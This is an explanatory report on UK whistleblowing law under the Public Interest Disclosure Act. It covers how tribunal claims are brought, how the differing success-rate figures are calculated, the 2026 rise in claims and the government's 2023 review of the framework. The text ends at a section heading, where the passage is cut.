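# UK whistleblowing reform and the proposed Office of the Whistleblower

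## What the present law protects and how a claim is brought

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing that one comes across through work, as when a nurse tells a regulator that a ward is unsafe or an accountant tells the directors that the books are false. In Great Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA) added protections for workers who blow the whistle to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. A worker whose report meets the statutory tests has made a "protected disclosure". An employer who sacks or mistreats the worker because of it acts unlawfully, and the worker can seek compensation in an employment tribunal, the specialist court for disputes at work. Northern Ireland has its own legislation.

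These rights cover how the employer treats the worker after the report, but they do not oblige anyone to investigate it. In its *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, the government tells employers that they are "not legally required to act on a whistleblowing disclosure", though it calls doing so good practice. They also do not need to have a whistleblowing policy. If an employer ignores a worker's warning about false invoices but nobody punishes the worker for sending it, the worker has no claim. Other laws may still apply, since fraud is a crime and employers have safety duties whether or not anybody complains. Parts of the financial sector are an exception, because the sector's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, requires larger banks and insurers to run reporting channels.

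Regulators have a similar freedom. The government names certain bodies, including the Financial Conduct Authority, as "prescribed persons" to whom workers may report with protection. Under its guidance for those bodies, *Whistleblowing*, also from April 2026, their response to a report depends on their existing powers and can range from one follow-up call to a large investigation. Regulations of 2017 require most of them to publish each year how many disclosures they received and on how many they decided to take further action, with a summary of that action. They must publish within six months of 31 March and leave out anything that could identify a whistleblower or an employer, so a worker cannot use the published information to find out what happened to a particular report.

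The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) traces PIDA to a run of scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s in which staff often knew of serious irregularities but kept quiet for fear of the consequences. The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, one of those usually cited, fits this account badly. When the ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, the public inquiry found that staff had warned the company several times about ferries sailing with their bow doors open. Managers had not acted on the warnings. PIDA addressed the fear of speaking up but left managers' inaction to a hoped-for change of culture. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* (2025), research by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton for a government review, lists that change as one of the law's three aims, alongside providing a route for reports and protecting those who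 make them.

### Which reports qualify

To be protected, a person must first count as a "worker", a term that is broader here than "employee" and broader than in most employment law. According to the government, it covers agency workers, some trainees, police constables, student nurses and midwives, self-employed NHS practitioners such as doctors and dentists, and applicants for certain NHS jobs. It also covers people who work under contract for a business at places the business does not control, such as a plumber whom a plumbing company sends to hotels. Protection starts on the first day of work and continues after the worker leaves.

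The law does not protect volunteers, non-executive directors, members of the armed forces, staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, or most self-employed people. Some of these people are likely to know about wrongdoing, such as non-executive directors, whose role on the board is to oversee the managers. Courts have occasionally extended the protection. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that Claire Gilham, a district judge who had complained about the effects of cuts on the courts, could claim whistleblowing protection even though judges have no contract of employment.

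The worker must then disclose information, which means facts, not just an accusation. The Employment Appeal Tribunal once illustrated the difference with a hospital. Telling managers that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying about yesterday gives them information, but saying only that they are breaking health and safety rules is an allegation. A threat to report does not count either, as the legal information site MyLawyer notes in *What qualifies as disclosure?*.

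The information must tend to show wrongdoing of a kind on the statutory list, whether past, present or likely in future. The list now has seven entries:

- a criminal offence, such as fraud by the employer
- a breach of a legal obligation, such as a failure to hold the right insurance
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment
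- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* added sexual harassment to the list on 6 April 2026. Workers could already get protection for such reports, but Brendan McAleese, a partner at the law firm Brabners, explains in *Whistleblowing & sexual harassment* (2026) that they often had to present what had happened as a breach of a legal obligation. The change therefore clarifies the law more than it extends protection, and a harassment report must still meet the other tests. The list has no general entry for serious risk, so someone who reports a harmful but lawful practice has to bring it under health and safety or the environment. This is one reason some campaigners want separate provision for people who work on AI.

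Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* bases protection on "the reasonable belief of the worker making the disclosure", so a worker who makes an honest mistake on reasonable grounds is still protected, even if the mistake is about the law. In 2007 the Court of Appeal let a college lecturer pursue his claim after he had reported what he believed was incitement to religious hatred, although no such offence existed at the time.

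The worker must also reasonably believe that the report serves the public interest, which generally means that the wrongdoing affects other people too. Tribunals may consider how many people it affects, how important the interests at stake are, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. These factors come from a 2017 Court of Appeal case in which an estate agent at Chestertons alleged that the firm had misstated its accounts, reducing the commission of about a hundred managers, including him. The court upheld a finding that he had met the test, so a report about the pay of that many colleagues can be enough, though the judges did not set a minimum number.

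Finally, the worker must report to a permitted recipient. The conditions are easiest to meet when that is the employer or whoever else is responsible for the wrongdoing. Workers can also report to a legal adviser, and those in government departments and statutory bodies can report to a minister. A worker who goes to a prescribed person must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. The conditions are strictest for disclosure to a journalist or on social media. The worker must hold the same belief in the information's truth, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. The worker also needs one of a short list of justifications, such as having already told the employer, expecting punishment for doing so, or reporting a failure of an "exceptionally serious nature", which the legislation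 does not define.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk at a home-care company emails her finance director in September 2026 to say that the company is billing the council for visits that no carer made. On 28 September he demotes her. On 2 November he dismisses her, citing poor performance. Her email should meet the tests above because it contains facts, they point to fraud, public money is involved, and she told her employer.

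She has two claims, because the law separates dismissal from lesser harm. The demotion is a "detriment", meaning harmful treatment short of dismissal. Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* gives every worker the right not to suffer a detriment for making a protected disclosure. This right applies against colleagues as well as bosses, so if the clerk's workmates had hounded her, they could be liable themselves. The company would also be liable, whether or not it knew, unless it had taken all reasonable steps to stop them. For the sacking she claims unfair dismissal, a right that only employees have. A worker who is not an employee, such as an agency nurse, claims for the loss of the job as another detriment. Tribunals apply a stricter causal test to dismissal than to detriment.

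She must normally notify Acas, the state conciliation service, before filing either claim. A conciliator then offers to help the two sides settle. Since 1 December 2025 this stage can last up to 12 weeks, twice as long as before, and if it fails Acas issues a certificate that leaves her at least one month to file, according to the law firm Wards in *Employment disputes*. Time spent in conciliation does not count towards the filing deadline, as the law firm Barcan Kirby explains in *Pausing the clock*. If she settles, any clause in the agreement that bars her from making a protected disclosure about the invoices has no legal force.

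The time limit for filing most tribunal claims, including both kinds of whistleblowing claim, rose from three months to six on 1 October 2026. The trade union law firm Thompsons reads section 152 and Schedule 12 of the 2025 Act as extending the limit for every type of claim except breach of contract, and Legal Choices' *Implementation timetable for the Employment Rights Act 2025* lists unfair dismissal, detriment and whistleblowing among the claims affected. Applicants for NHS jobs bring their claims under separate regulations, and the employment consultancy Peninsula reports that the government has amended these to extend the limit in the same way.

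The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the new six-month limit applies only where the employment ended, or the act complained of took place, on or after 1 October 2026. The clerk therefore has until 1 May 2027 to claim for her dismissal, but only until 27 December 2026 to claim for her demotion, which happened three days before the new limit took effect. Conciliation would extend either deadline. She could also have longer to claim for the demotion if it was part of a series of detriments that continued past 1 October, since the time limit would then run from the last of them. A tribunal can also accept a late claim if it was not reasonably practicable to file in time.

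A much shorter deadline applies if she wants her wages to continue while she waits. An employee who alleges dismissal for a protected disclosure can ask for interim relief, an early order that keeps the contract or the pay running until the full hearing. She must file the claim within seven days of the end of her employment, here by 9 November, and the tribunal cannot extend this deadline. In *Mr Neil Harrison v FMH Conveyors International Ltd* (2026), a judge in Cambridge refused interim relief to a man who had no lawyer. His job had ended on 19 March, and he applied on 14 April. He applied under the same section of the Act, which also covers dismissed safety representatives and a few other groups, and the judge's order deals only with the dates.

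A week is too short for conciliation, so the clerk can file her dismissal claim without an Acas certificate. This exemption covers only the unfair dismissal complaint. If she includes the demotion on the same form without a certificate, the tribunal will reject that part. *Applications for interim relief* (2026), joint guidance from the presidents of the tribunals in England and Wales and in Scotland, sets out this limit and adds that a claimant may still get a certificate first.

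A single judge normally hears the application by video in no more than three hours: an hour to read the papers, half an hour for each side's argument, and an hour to decide and give reasons. Witnesses rarely give evidence. Most applications fail. To succeed, the clerk must show a "pretty good chance" of winning at the full hearing. The courts have put this standard nearer to certainty than to probability, so a judge who thinks the clerk will probably win must still refuse. She must meet the standard on every element of the claim, including the reason for the dismissal. Her employer says it dismissed her for poor performance. Unless she has clear evidence that this is false, such as an email from the director connecting the sacking to her report, the judge will leave the question to the full hearing.

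If a dismissed whistleblower wins interim relief, the tribunal first asks whether her employer will take her back. If it will not, the tribunal orders it to keep paying her without requiring her to work. The employer cannot recover that money if she later loses her case, which partly explains why interim relief is hard to get.

The presidents estimate that tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 applications for these hearings a year. They report that most individual offices now get about that many each month, largely in whistleblowing cases and often with signs that the applicant used AI to write them. Tribunals postpone other hearings to make room, so sparing a few claimants the wait means that others wait longer, presumably including some whistleblowers. The government is consulting on whether to extend the seven-day deadline for applying to 14 days. That would help people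 like Mr Harrison only if they acted quite quickly, and it would not change the "pretty good chance" test.

Everyone else has to wait for a hearing. In September 2026, the firm Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors put the backlog at a record 70,000 single claims, with hearings stretching into 2029 (*Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High*, 2026). When the clerk's case is heard, the tribunal will ask whether her email was a protected disclosure and whether it was the reason for what the company did to her, but it does not have to decide whether the company cheated the council.

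If she wins, there is no upper limit on compensation. The tribunal can also order the company to give her back her job or an equivalent one. It can reduce her award by up to a quarter if she made the report in bad faith, for instance out of a grudge. It cannot order an inquiry into the invoices, but she can tick a box on the claim form to have the tribunal send details of her claim to the relevant regulator, which then decides what to do, much as if she had written to it herself.

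### Amendments since 1998, and who is pressing for more

Parliament's changes of 25 June 2013 added the public interest test, chiefly because a 2002 ruling had obliged tribunals to treat a complaint about a worker's own contract as potential whistleblowing. In exchange, Parliament dropped the requirement that a worker act in good faith and kept motive only as a ground for reducing the award. It also made employers liable when a whistleblower's colleagues retaliate. A 2011 case had exposed this gap in the law. The Court of Appeal found that nurses at a Manchester walk-in centre had no remedy against their employer when other staff turned on them for questioning a co-worker's qualifications.

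Legislation in 2015 gave ministers the power to protect applicants for NHS jobs and to make prescribed persons publish annual counts of the disclosures they receive. A separate order that year extended protection to student nurses and student midwives. None of these amendments required employers or regulators to investigate disclosures.

Four bodies come up repeatedly in the debate over reform. Protect, a charity founded in 1993 as Public Concern at Work, runs a free advice line for whistleblowers and has campaigned for a legal duty on employers to investigate. WhistleblowersUK, a support and campaign group, wants an independent Office of the Whistleblower, a public body that would set standards and could order investigations and redress. The all-party parliamentary group for whistleblowing, made up of MPs and peers, has no formal powers. It has also argued for the Office, and WhistleblowersUK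 has served as the group's secretariat. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is responsible for the law. The government created that department in July 2026 by merging the business and technology ministries (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026), so older documents refer to the Department for Business and Trade.

The department's current work on whistleblowing began in March 2023, when a Conservative government launched a review of the framework, according to the law firm BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. The department published the research more than two years later, and ministers took another nine months to say what they would do with it. Kate Dearden, the minister responsible, said in a written answer of 24 April 2026 that a consultation would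 open in the summer, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). The consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), opened in October, and ministers expect to respond during 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July 1998 | PIDA becomes law |
| 2 July 1999 | Its protections for workers take effect |
| 25 June 2013 | The public interest test arrives, the good faith condition goes, and employers become liable for retaliation by colleagues |
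| 26 March 2015 | The Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 becomes law, with powers on regulators' annual reports and NHS applicants |
| 6 April 2015 | Student nurses and midwives gain protection |
| 1 April 2017 | The duty on most prescribed persons to report annually takes effect |
| March 2023 | The government launches its review of the framework |
| 14 July 2025 | The Department for Business and Trade publishes the Grant Thornton report |
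| 1 December 2025 | The maximum period for Acas conciliation rises from six to 12 weeks |
| 18 December 2025 | The Employment Rights Act 2025 becomes law |
| 6 April 2026 | Sexual harassment becomes a category of wrongdoing in its own right |
| 15 April 2026 | The government announces that it will consult on whistleblowing law |
| 22 June 2026 | The tribunal presidents' guidance on interim relief takes effect |
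| July 2026 | The business department merges with the technology department |
| 1 October 2026 | The time limit for most tribunal claims rises from three to six months |
| 12 October 2026 | The consultation on whistleblowing law and Serious Fraud Office rewards opens |
| 8 January 2027 | The consultation closes |

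## How often tribunal claims succeed, and why they fail

Campaigners and lawyers say that 3%, 4% or 12% of whistleblowing claims succeed. The figures differ mainly because they are based on different totals. Most claims are settled or withdrawn before a tribunal decides them, so successful claims are a very small share of all claims but a several times larger share of those that reach a full hearing.

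### Where the figures come from

In *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*, the barrister Joseph England (2023) traced the 3% figure to Ministry of Justice statistics on the outcomes of 1,961 whistleblowing claims in 2020–21. The pandemic disrupted hearings for much of that year, but the ministry has not published a complete breakdown by claim type since, because the tribunals changed computer systems.

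| Outcome of whistleblowing claims, 2020–21 | Share |
|---|---|
| Settled through Acas | 33% |
| Withdrawn, including private settlements | 28% |
| Dismissed after the claimant withdrew | 11% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Struck out | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Dismissed at a preliminary hearing | 2% |
| Won by default judgment | 1% |
| Dismissed by a judge on first reading the papers | 1% |
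| Ended in some other way | 1% |

The origin of the 4% is less clear. In *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of the Grant Thornton report, Amanda Paterson writes that the report found "only around 4%" of claims succeed. The text of the report's chapter on tribunals does not give that rate, but a chart there shows the average outcomes of claims that closed between April 2014 and March 2021. The 4% may therefore be the share won at a hearing over those seven years. It could also be the 2020–21 figure with default judgments added. Either way, it comes from the same official series as the 3% and covers all closed claims, so it does not independently corroborate the 3%.

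The 12% comes from *Making whistleblowing work for society*, for which University of Greenwich researchers Vandekerckhove and William (2020) collected employment tribunal judgments in England and Wales from 2015 to 2018. They excluded claims that claimants withdrew before a preliminary hearing, the stage at which a judge settles the issues and may throw out a hopeless case. Claimants won 72 of the remaining 603 cases. The annual success rate ranged from 9% to 13%.

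The all-party parliamentary group for whistleblowing published the study and used it to argue for an Office of the Whistleblower. In the foreword, the group's chair, Mary Robinson MP, questioned whether tribunals were the right place for these cases. Georgina Halford-Hall, chief executive of WhistleblowersUK, wrote in the introduction that only 12% of whistleblowers bring a successful case, and added that many others change jobs or withdraw their claims before a judgment. Without that qualification, readers could easily take the 12% as the chance of success for anyone who files a claim, or even for anyone who blows the whistle.

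Other counts of judgments give similar results. Rachel Rothwell reports in *Blowing the whistle* that the International Bar Association found claimants won 13.8% of 224 UK cases in 2018. Vandekerckhove and William counted 182 cases for that year, of which claimants won 12.6%.

### The same claims counted in different ways

In the 2020–21 statistics, claimants won 3% of all whistleblowing claims at a hearing and lost 10%. They therefore won about 23% of the claims decided at a hearing, which Joseph England rounds to a quarter. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 27%. Including claims that judges struck out or dismissed early lowers the success rate to 12%.

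Of the 603 Greenwich cases, grouped in the same way, 51 were withdrawn after the preliminary stage and 50 were settled. Judges decided the other 502, and dismissed 117 of those at the preliminary stage.

| What counts as success | Out of which claims | Official figures, 2020–21 | Greenwich cases, 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win | All claims | 3% | not covered |
| A win | Claims that reached a preliminary hearing | not available | 12% |
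| A win | Claims that a judge decided at any stage | 12% | 14% |
| A win | Claims that a judge decided after the preliminary stage | 23% | 19% |
| A win or a recorded settlement | All claims in the data | 36% | 20% |

The two sources give roughly similar success rates when cases are counted on a comparable basis. A claimant who takes a case to a decision has perhaps a one in five chance of winning, though few claimants get that far.

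Whether the system seems to be failing depends heavily on how one counts settlements. The Grant Thornton report classed 38% of whistleblowing outcomes between 2014 and 2021 as favourable to the employee, against 42% for all types of claim. Because outright wins are so rare, the report must have counted most Acas settlements as favourable. Joseph England estimates that about two-thirds of whistleblowing claims settle, assuming that most withdrawals follow a private deal. But some claimants withdraw because they have run out of money or stamina, and the statistics do not separate them from those who were paid.

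A settlement may be worth a year's salary or very little. The terms are usually confidential, and no judge rules on whether the employer punished a whistleblower. One whistleblower in the Grant Thornton research said they had settled to avoid a published judgment that future employers could find online. Others turned down offers because they wanted their concerns aired in public.

Settlements also affect which cases reach a hearing. If employers settle the strongest claims, the rest will fail more often than whistleblowing claims in general would. But employers also settle weak claims, because they rarely recover their legal costs even when they win. The success rate at hearings is therefore a poor guide to how many claims deserved to succeed.

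Whistleblowing claims succeed much less often than the average tribunal claim. Across all types in 2020–21, claimants won 8% of claims at a hearing and lost 5%, so they won about three in five of those heard. That average includes many disputes over unpaid wages, which a payslip may resolve. Discrimination claims are a closer comparison because they also depend on a manager's motive. Claimants won 3% of race and disability claims and 2% of age claims. They lost 12% of race claims at a hearing, slightly more than whistleblowers did. Joseph England does not give a separate figure for ordinary unfair dismissal.

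Of the 603 whistleblowing cases in the Greenwich study, 247 also included a discrimination claim. Of those discrimination claims, 26 (10.5%) succeeded, compared with 11.9% of the whistleblowing claims. The law makes discrimination somewhat easier to prove, because once a claimant has shown facts that suggest it, the employer must prove an innocent explanation. Discrimination claims still failed about as often, which suggests that motive is hard to prove under either set of rules and that changing the burden of proof might help whistleblowers less than its supporters hope.

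### Proving why the employer acted

A claimant can lose because her report did not qualify for protection or because the employer treated her as it did for some other reason. Nobody has published a reliable count of which happens more often. Vandekerckhove and William did not break down the reasons for the 313 claims dismissed after the preliminary stage. The Grant Thornton researchers tried to extract such details from judgments from 2017 to 2023 with a generative AI model, but gave up because the results were too inaccurate.

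The law sets two tests for the employer's reason. In a detriment claim, the worker succeeds if the disclosure materially influenced the treatment, meaning it had more than a trivial effect. The Court of Appeal adopted this test in 2011, in the case of the Manchester walk-in centre nurses. In an unfair dismissal claim, the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal.

The accounts clerk from the previous section could therefore win one claim and lose the other on the same evidence. Suppose the tribunal finds that her finance director demoted and then sacked her mainly because she kept making mistakes, and partly because of her email about the false invoices. She would win her claim over the demotion but lose her whistleblowing claim over the dismissal, even though the dismissal probably cost her far more money.

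The rules on who must prove the reason also differ. In a detriment claim, the employer must show why it acted. In a dismissal claim, it must do so only if the employee has worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, currently two years. An employee with shorter service must prove that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, usually from documents the employer holds.

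A whistleblowing claim can depend on whose reasons the tribunal examines. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a new recruit told her line manager that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer discounts. He pressed her to retract and then falsely portrayed her as a poor performer. The company asked another manager to decide her future, and that manager believed the portrayal and dismissed her in good faith. The Supreme Court held that the disclosure was still the reason for the dismissal. If someone above the employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed for whistleblowing and hides this behind an invented reason, the tribunal must look past the invented reason to the real one. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by giving the decision to someone unaware of the real reason, but the ruling does not normally cover a lie told by a colleague of the same rank.

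The employer won in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). Ms Kong, the bank's head of financial audit, warned in a draft audit report that a template agreement gave the bank too little protection. The head of legal disagreed, and complained that Ms Kong had questioned her professional integrity. Senior managers then dismissed Ms Kong. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's finding that they did so because of how she had treated her colleague, not because of her disclosure. It told tribunals to look closely at employers who give this kind of explanation, but declined to limit the explanation to cases where the whistleblower had behaved wholly unreasonably.

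Some such distinction is necessary, because otherwise an employer could never discipline a worker for screaming abuse while reporting a fraud. But a report of wrongdoing nearly always implies that somebody was dishonest or incompetent, and that person may well be offended. The employer can then say that it objected to the tone of the report. Ms Kong did win her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal, so a failed whistleblowing claim does not always leave the claimant with nothing.

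Claimants can sometimes avoid the stricter test for dismissal. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that two directors' decision to dismiss a chief executive was itself a detriment, so he could sue them personally and recover his losses from the dismissal.

The Greenwich data give a rough idea of how often the two tests produce different results. The researchers recorded the outcome of an unfair dismissal claim in 66 cases where the whistleblowing claim succeeded. The dismissal claim also succeeded in 54 of these cases and failed in nine. Six of the 28 women and three of the 38 men lost their dismissal claims. These numbers are too small to be confident of a gender gap, though Vandekerckhove and William treat them as evidence of one. The data also cannot show how many claimants lost outright because they had complained only of dismissal.

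Successful claimants often rely on a pattern of conduct, since few managers put a retaliatory motive in writing. In a case described by TLW Solicitors (2026), a tribunal in Cambridge found that a university had subjected a Professor Evans to several detriments for making protected disclosures. The tribunal pointed to "pre-determined outcomes", "rubber-stamped" decisions, sparse documentation and repeated delays. Someone dismissed within weeks of making a report has much less evidence of such a pattern.

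### Lawyers, costs and delay

Employers are far more likely than whistleblowers to have a lawyer. In the Greenwich cases where representation was known, lawyers acted for 84% of employers and 41% of claimants. The claimants' share fell to 34% in 2018, when nearly half represented themselves. Public Concern at Work, now Protect, found that 53% of whistleblowing claimants had no lawyer in judgments from 2011 to 2013, before the period Greenwich studied, according to theHRDIRECTOR.

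The study's tables show that 40 of the 219 claimants with legal representation succeeded (18%), compared with 18 of the 222 who represented themselves (8%). Vandekerckhove and William also compared the two sides' representation in each case. Claimants with weaker representation than the employer won 6% of the time, those on equal terms 16%, and those with stronger representation 44%, though the last group had only 34 cases.

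Lawyers and insurers turn down cases they expect to lose, so these differences do not show how much a lawyer improves the odds. One whistleblower told the Grant Thornton researchers that an insurer would not provide cover without an expensive assessment of the claim's merits. Still, an unrepresented claimant could lose a good case, because she has to identify each disclosure, match it to a category of wrongdoing and connect it to each act of retaliation, while the employer's barrister looks for gaps.

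In the study's cases where representation was known, 27 of 217 women and 38 of 312 men won their whistleblowing claims, which is 12% of each. Women were less likely to have lawyers (39%, compared with 43% of men). Protect's *Report ‘Making Whistleblowing Work’ into ET outcomes* describes female whistleblowers as less likely to have representation or to succeed, but the part about success is a misunderstanding of the study. The researchers did report a difference in success, but it was in linked unfair dismissal claims and rests on nine cases.

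Legal aid is not available for a whistleblowing claim unless it also involves discrimination. Paterson puts claimants' legal costs at tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds. Each side normally pays its own costs whatever the result. This protects losing claimants from the employer's bill, which some of the whistleblowers interviewed by Grant Thornton valued. But it also means that winners have to pay their lawyers out of their compensation. For example, a claimant who spent £50,000 on lawyers and won £40,000 would end up £10,000 worse off.

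Tribunals can depart from this rule when a party behaves unreasonably or brings a hopeless case. In the 2011–13 judgments, they ordered claimants to pay costs four times as often as they ordered employers to. The Grant Thornton report cites awards to whistleblowers from £100,000 to more than £1 million, but campaigners chose these examples. The report also records complaints that compensation is usually low.

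Long waits add to the pressure to settle or give up. Vandekerckhove and William measured the time from a worker's first report to the tribunal hearing, where the judgment allowed it. Among these claimants, 24% had waited more than two years in 2015, and 46% had in 2018. That period includes the time before the employer retaliated, so the tribunals were not responsible for all of it. The share of claimants who mentioned sick leave rose from 24% to 39% over the same years.

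The queue has since grown. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), employment tribunals received 14,000 single claims between April and June 2026 and closed 6,100. At that pace, they would need almost three years to clear the 70,000 already open, even with no new claims. By the time of a hearing, witnesses may have moved on and memories may have faded. This tends to hurt the side that relies more on testimony, usually the worker, who may have lost access to her work email on the day she left.

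### Whether weak claims are presented as whistleblowing

Many employers' lawyers attribute the low success rate to the claims themselves. Matt Wishart, a lawyer at the firm Halborns, argues that many are grievances about management style or personal treatment "dressed up as whistleblowing". He thinks some claimants misunderstand the law and others use the label tactically. A whistleblowing claim has no minimum service requirement and no cap on compensation, whereas an employee needs two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, and the main part of the compensation is capped at a year's pay or a fixed sum, whichever is lower.

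Tribunals see some claims that fall well short of the legal test. Rose (2026), in *All-staff email from disgruntled employee was not protected disclosure*, reports on an employee of a claims firm who had emailed all its staff under the heading "Why I wasn't at the Christmas party". One case does not show how common such claims are. Halborns points out that none of the 519 whistleblowing cases in official figures for July to September 2025 succeeded. At the 2020–21 success rate, about 16 would have, so the zero is unlikely to be due to chance. But Halborns does not say how many of the 519 reached a hearing, and the official breakdown by type covers only claims on the tribunals' newer computer system, so it may miss some of the oldest cases, which are the most likely to have reached a judgment.

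If the tactical explanation is right, many claimants should have less than two years' service. In the Greenwich study, 111 of the 271 claimants whose length of service was known (41%) had less than two years, so they could not bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. In 2018, a tribunal in *Dr Vargo v Kingston University* rejected claims of detriment and dismissal for whistleblowing and found that the claimant had too little service to bring a further claim.

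These facts fit the tactical explanation, but they would also fit if every claimant were sincere. Employers can sack new staff more easily, so a new recruit who reports wrongdoing is at greater risk, and whistleblowing law offers one of the few remedies. Ms Jhuti, for example, had been at Royal Mail for less than a year. A better test would be whether claimants with short service lose more often than the rest, but Vandekerckhove and William did not publish that comparison. In any case, the other 59% had enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, although some may have wanted to avoid the cap.

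The end of tribunal fees offers another partial test. Until the Supreme Court struck the fees down in July 2017, it cost up to £1,200 to take a whistleblowing claim to a hearing. If fees had been keeping out large numbers of weak claims, the success rate should have fallen afterwards. In the Greenwich cases, it was 9% in 2015 (14 wins) and 13% in 2018 (23 wins). With so few wins, this evidence is limited, but it doesn't support the idea that many more weak claims followed.

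The tactical incentive to claim for whistleblowing will shrink on 1 January 2027, when changes under the *Employment Rights Act 2025* cut the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal from two years to six months and remove the cap on compensation. An employee with nine months' service will then be able to make the employer justify the dismissal without having to prove that she blew the whistle. If she also claims for whistleblowing, the employer will have to prove its reason for dismissing her in that claim too.

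Some reasons to plead whistleblowing will remain. Employees in their first six months will still have no ordinary claim, nor will workers who are not employees, and interim relief will still be unavailable in ordinary cases. But if tactical pleading is widespread, whistleblowing claims from people with six months to two years' service should become less common after January, and the success rate should eventually rise. At the tribunals' current speed, the results may not be clear until 2029.

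### The rise in claims in 2026

Whistleblowing claims in January to March 2026 were 112% higher than a year earlier, according to the consultancy Peninsula's summary of the official figures. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims of all kinds also rose, by 39% in a year. The next quarter's statistics show single claims up 28% on the same months of 2025.

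The 112% figure probably overstates the growth in whistleblowing claims. It relies on the breakdown by type, and the number of claims recorded on the newer system would have risen as tribunals moved cases onto it, even if workers had filed no more claims. The categories also depend on which boxes claimants tick on the form. Peninsula reports rises of 122% in minimum wage claims and 79% in disability discrimination claims, also far above the overall figure, and this may be because claimants now tick more boxes on each form. Whistleblowing claims had already been increasing for years. *Whistleblowing in the UK* (Howard, 2025) gives a rise of 92% between 2015 and 2023.

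Specialists disagree about why whistleblower reports have risen. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, lists three possible causes: better channels for speaking up, poor corporate governance, and AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. Wishart thinks the main cause is that more claimants label their claims as whistleblowing, and adds that claims drafted with AI often read well but rarely meet the legal test. In Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, one in three employers who had seen more disputes named AI-written complaints as a significant cause, though employers are only one side in those disputes. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that employment judges describe the evidence that AI is making claims more complex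 as anecdotal.

The law firm Anthony Collins suggests that publicity about the Employment Rights Bill may have made workers more aware of their rights. This could explain part of the general rise, but not why whistleblowing claims would grow faster than others. The addition of sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing cannot explain the first-quarter jump either, because it took effect only in April 2026.

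The success rate should fall if AI mainly helps people file weak claims, but it could hold steady or rise if AI helps workers present good claims properly when they can't afford a lawyer. The statistics don't yet show which is happening, because many of the claims filed in 2026 are still waiting for a hearing. The ministry has also suspended its annual figures on how many claimants have a lawyer while it combines data from the old and new systems.

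## The government's 2023 review and what it found

Tribunal statistics cover only whistleblowers who sue. On 27 March 2023 the government launched a broader review of whether the law still met its original aims. *All change?*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that in March 2021 the then business ministry had promised a review without giving a date for it.

In its terms of reference, *Review of the whistleblowing framework* (2023), the Department for Business and Trade said the review would measure the law against PIDA's aims of providing a route for reports, protecting those who make them and changing workplace culture. The department also asked what wider effects the law had produced, whether people could find information about it, and what a good response to a report looks like. It acknowledged calls to "reorganise responsibilities for whistleblowing" but did not ask whether Britain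 needed a new public body.

The department excluded evidence about people with no workplace relationship to the organisation they report, such as journalists, witnesses and parties to a business deal. The researchers could still ask whether the legal definition of "worker" was too narrow. They could not assess the special arrangements in finance and the NHS, or the rules for national security staff, police officers and people working abroad. They also did not analyse case law or compare Britain with other countries, so their work contains no evidence on whether a foreign model would work better.

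### How Grant Thornton gathered the evidence

The accountancy firm collected its material between September and December 2023.

| Source | What it consisted of |
|---|---|
| Literature | 67 works: 26 by interested organisations, 14 academic, 12 journalistic, and 15 from parliamentary, government, public or international bodies |
| Interviews | 35: 14 whistleblowers, 13 representatives of prescribed persons, eight employers |
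| Focus groups | Six: two of prescribed persons, two of whistleblowers and their organisations, one of employers, one of legal professionals |
| Tribunal statistics | 2014 to March 2023, with outcomes only to March 2021 |
| Prescribed persons' annual reports | Five years to March 2022 |

Grant Thornton held fewer than the 40 interviews it had planned because too few employers agreed to take part, and only two people came to the employers' focus group. It also had to drop a planned focus group for trade unions because few responded. When the review began, Thompsons' *Whistleblowing review* had pointed out that the department's list of groups it wanted to hear from did not include unions.

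How the researchers found people also affects what the evidence can show. Five whistleblowing organisations supplied literature and suggested interviewees, and three of them, Protect, WhistleblowersUK and Parrhesia, agreed to be named. People who contact such organisations have usually run into trouble. The employers were Grant Thornton's own clients or contacts of the department and the whistleblowing organisations. Employers who volunteer to discuss whistleblowing probably handle it better than most.

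In *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, Grant Thornton warns that its evidence is mostly negative because people whose concerns were quietly resolved are hard to find. It did not weight any view above another or count how many interviewees held each. The interviews can show how things go wrong, but not how often. The abandoned AI analysis of tribunal judgments, which was to cover 6,784 documents, might have supplied firmer evidence.

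### Who can report, and to whom

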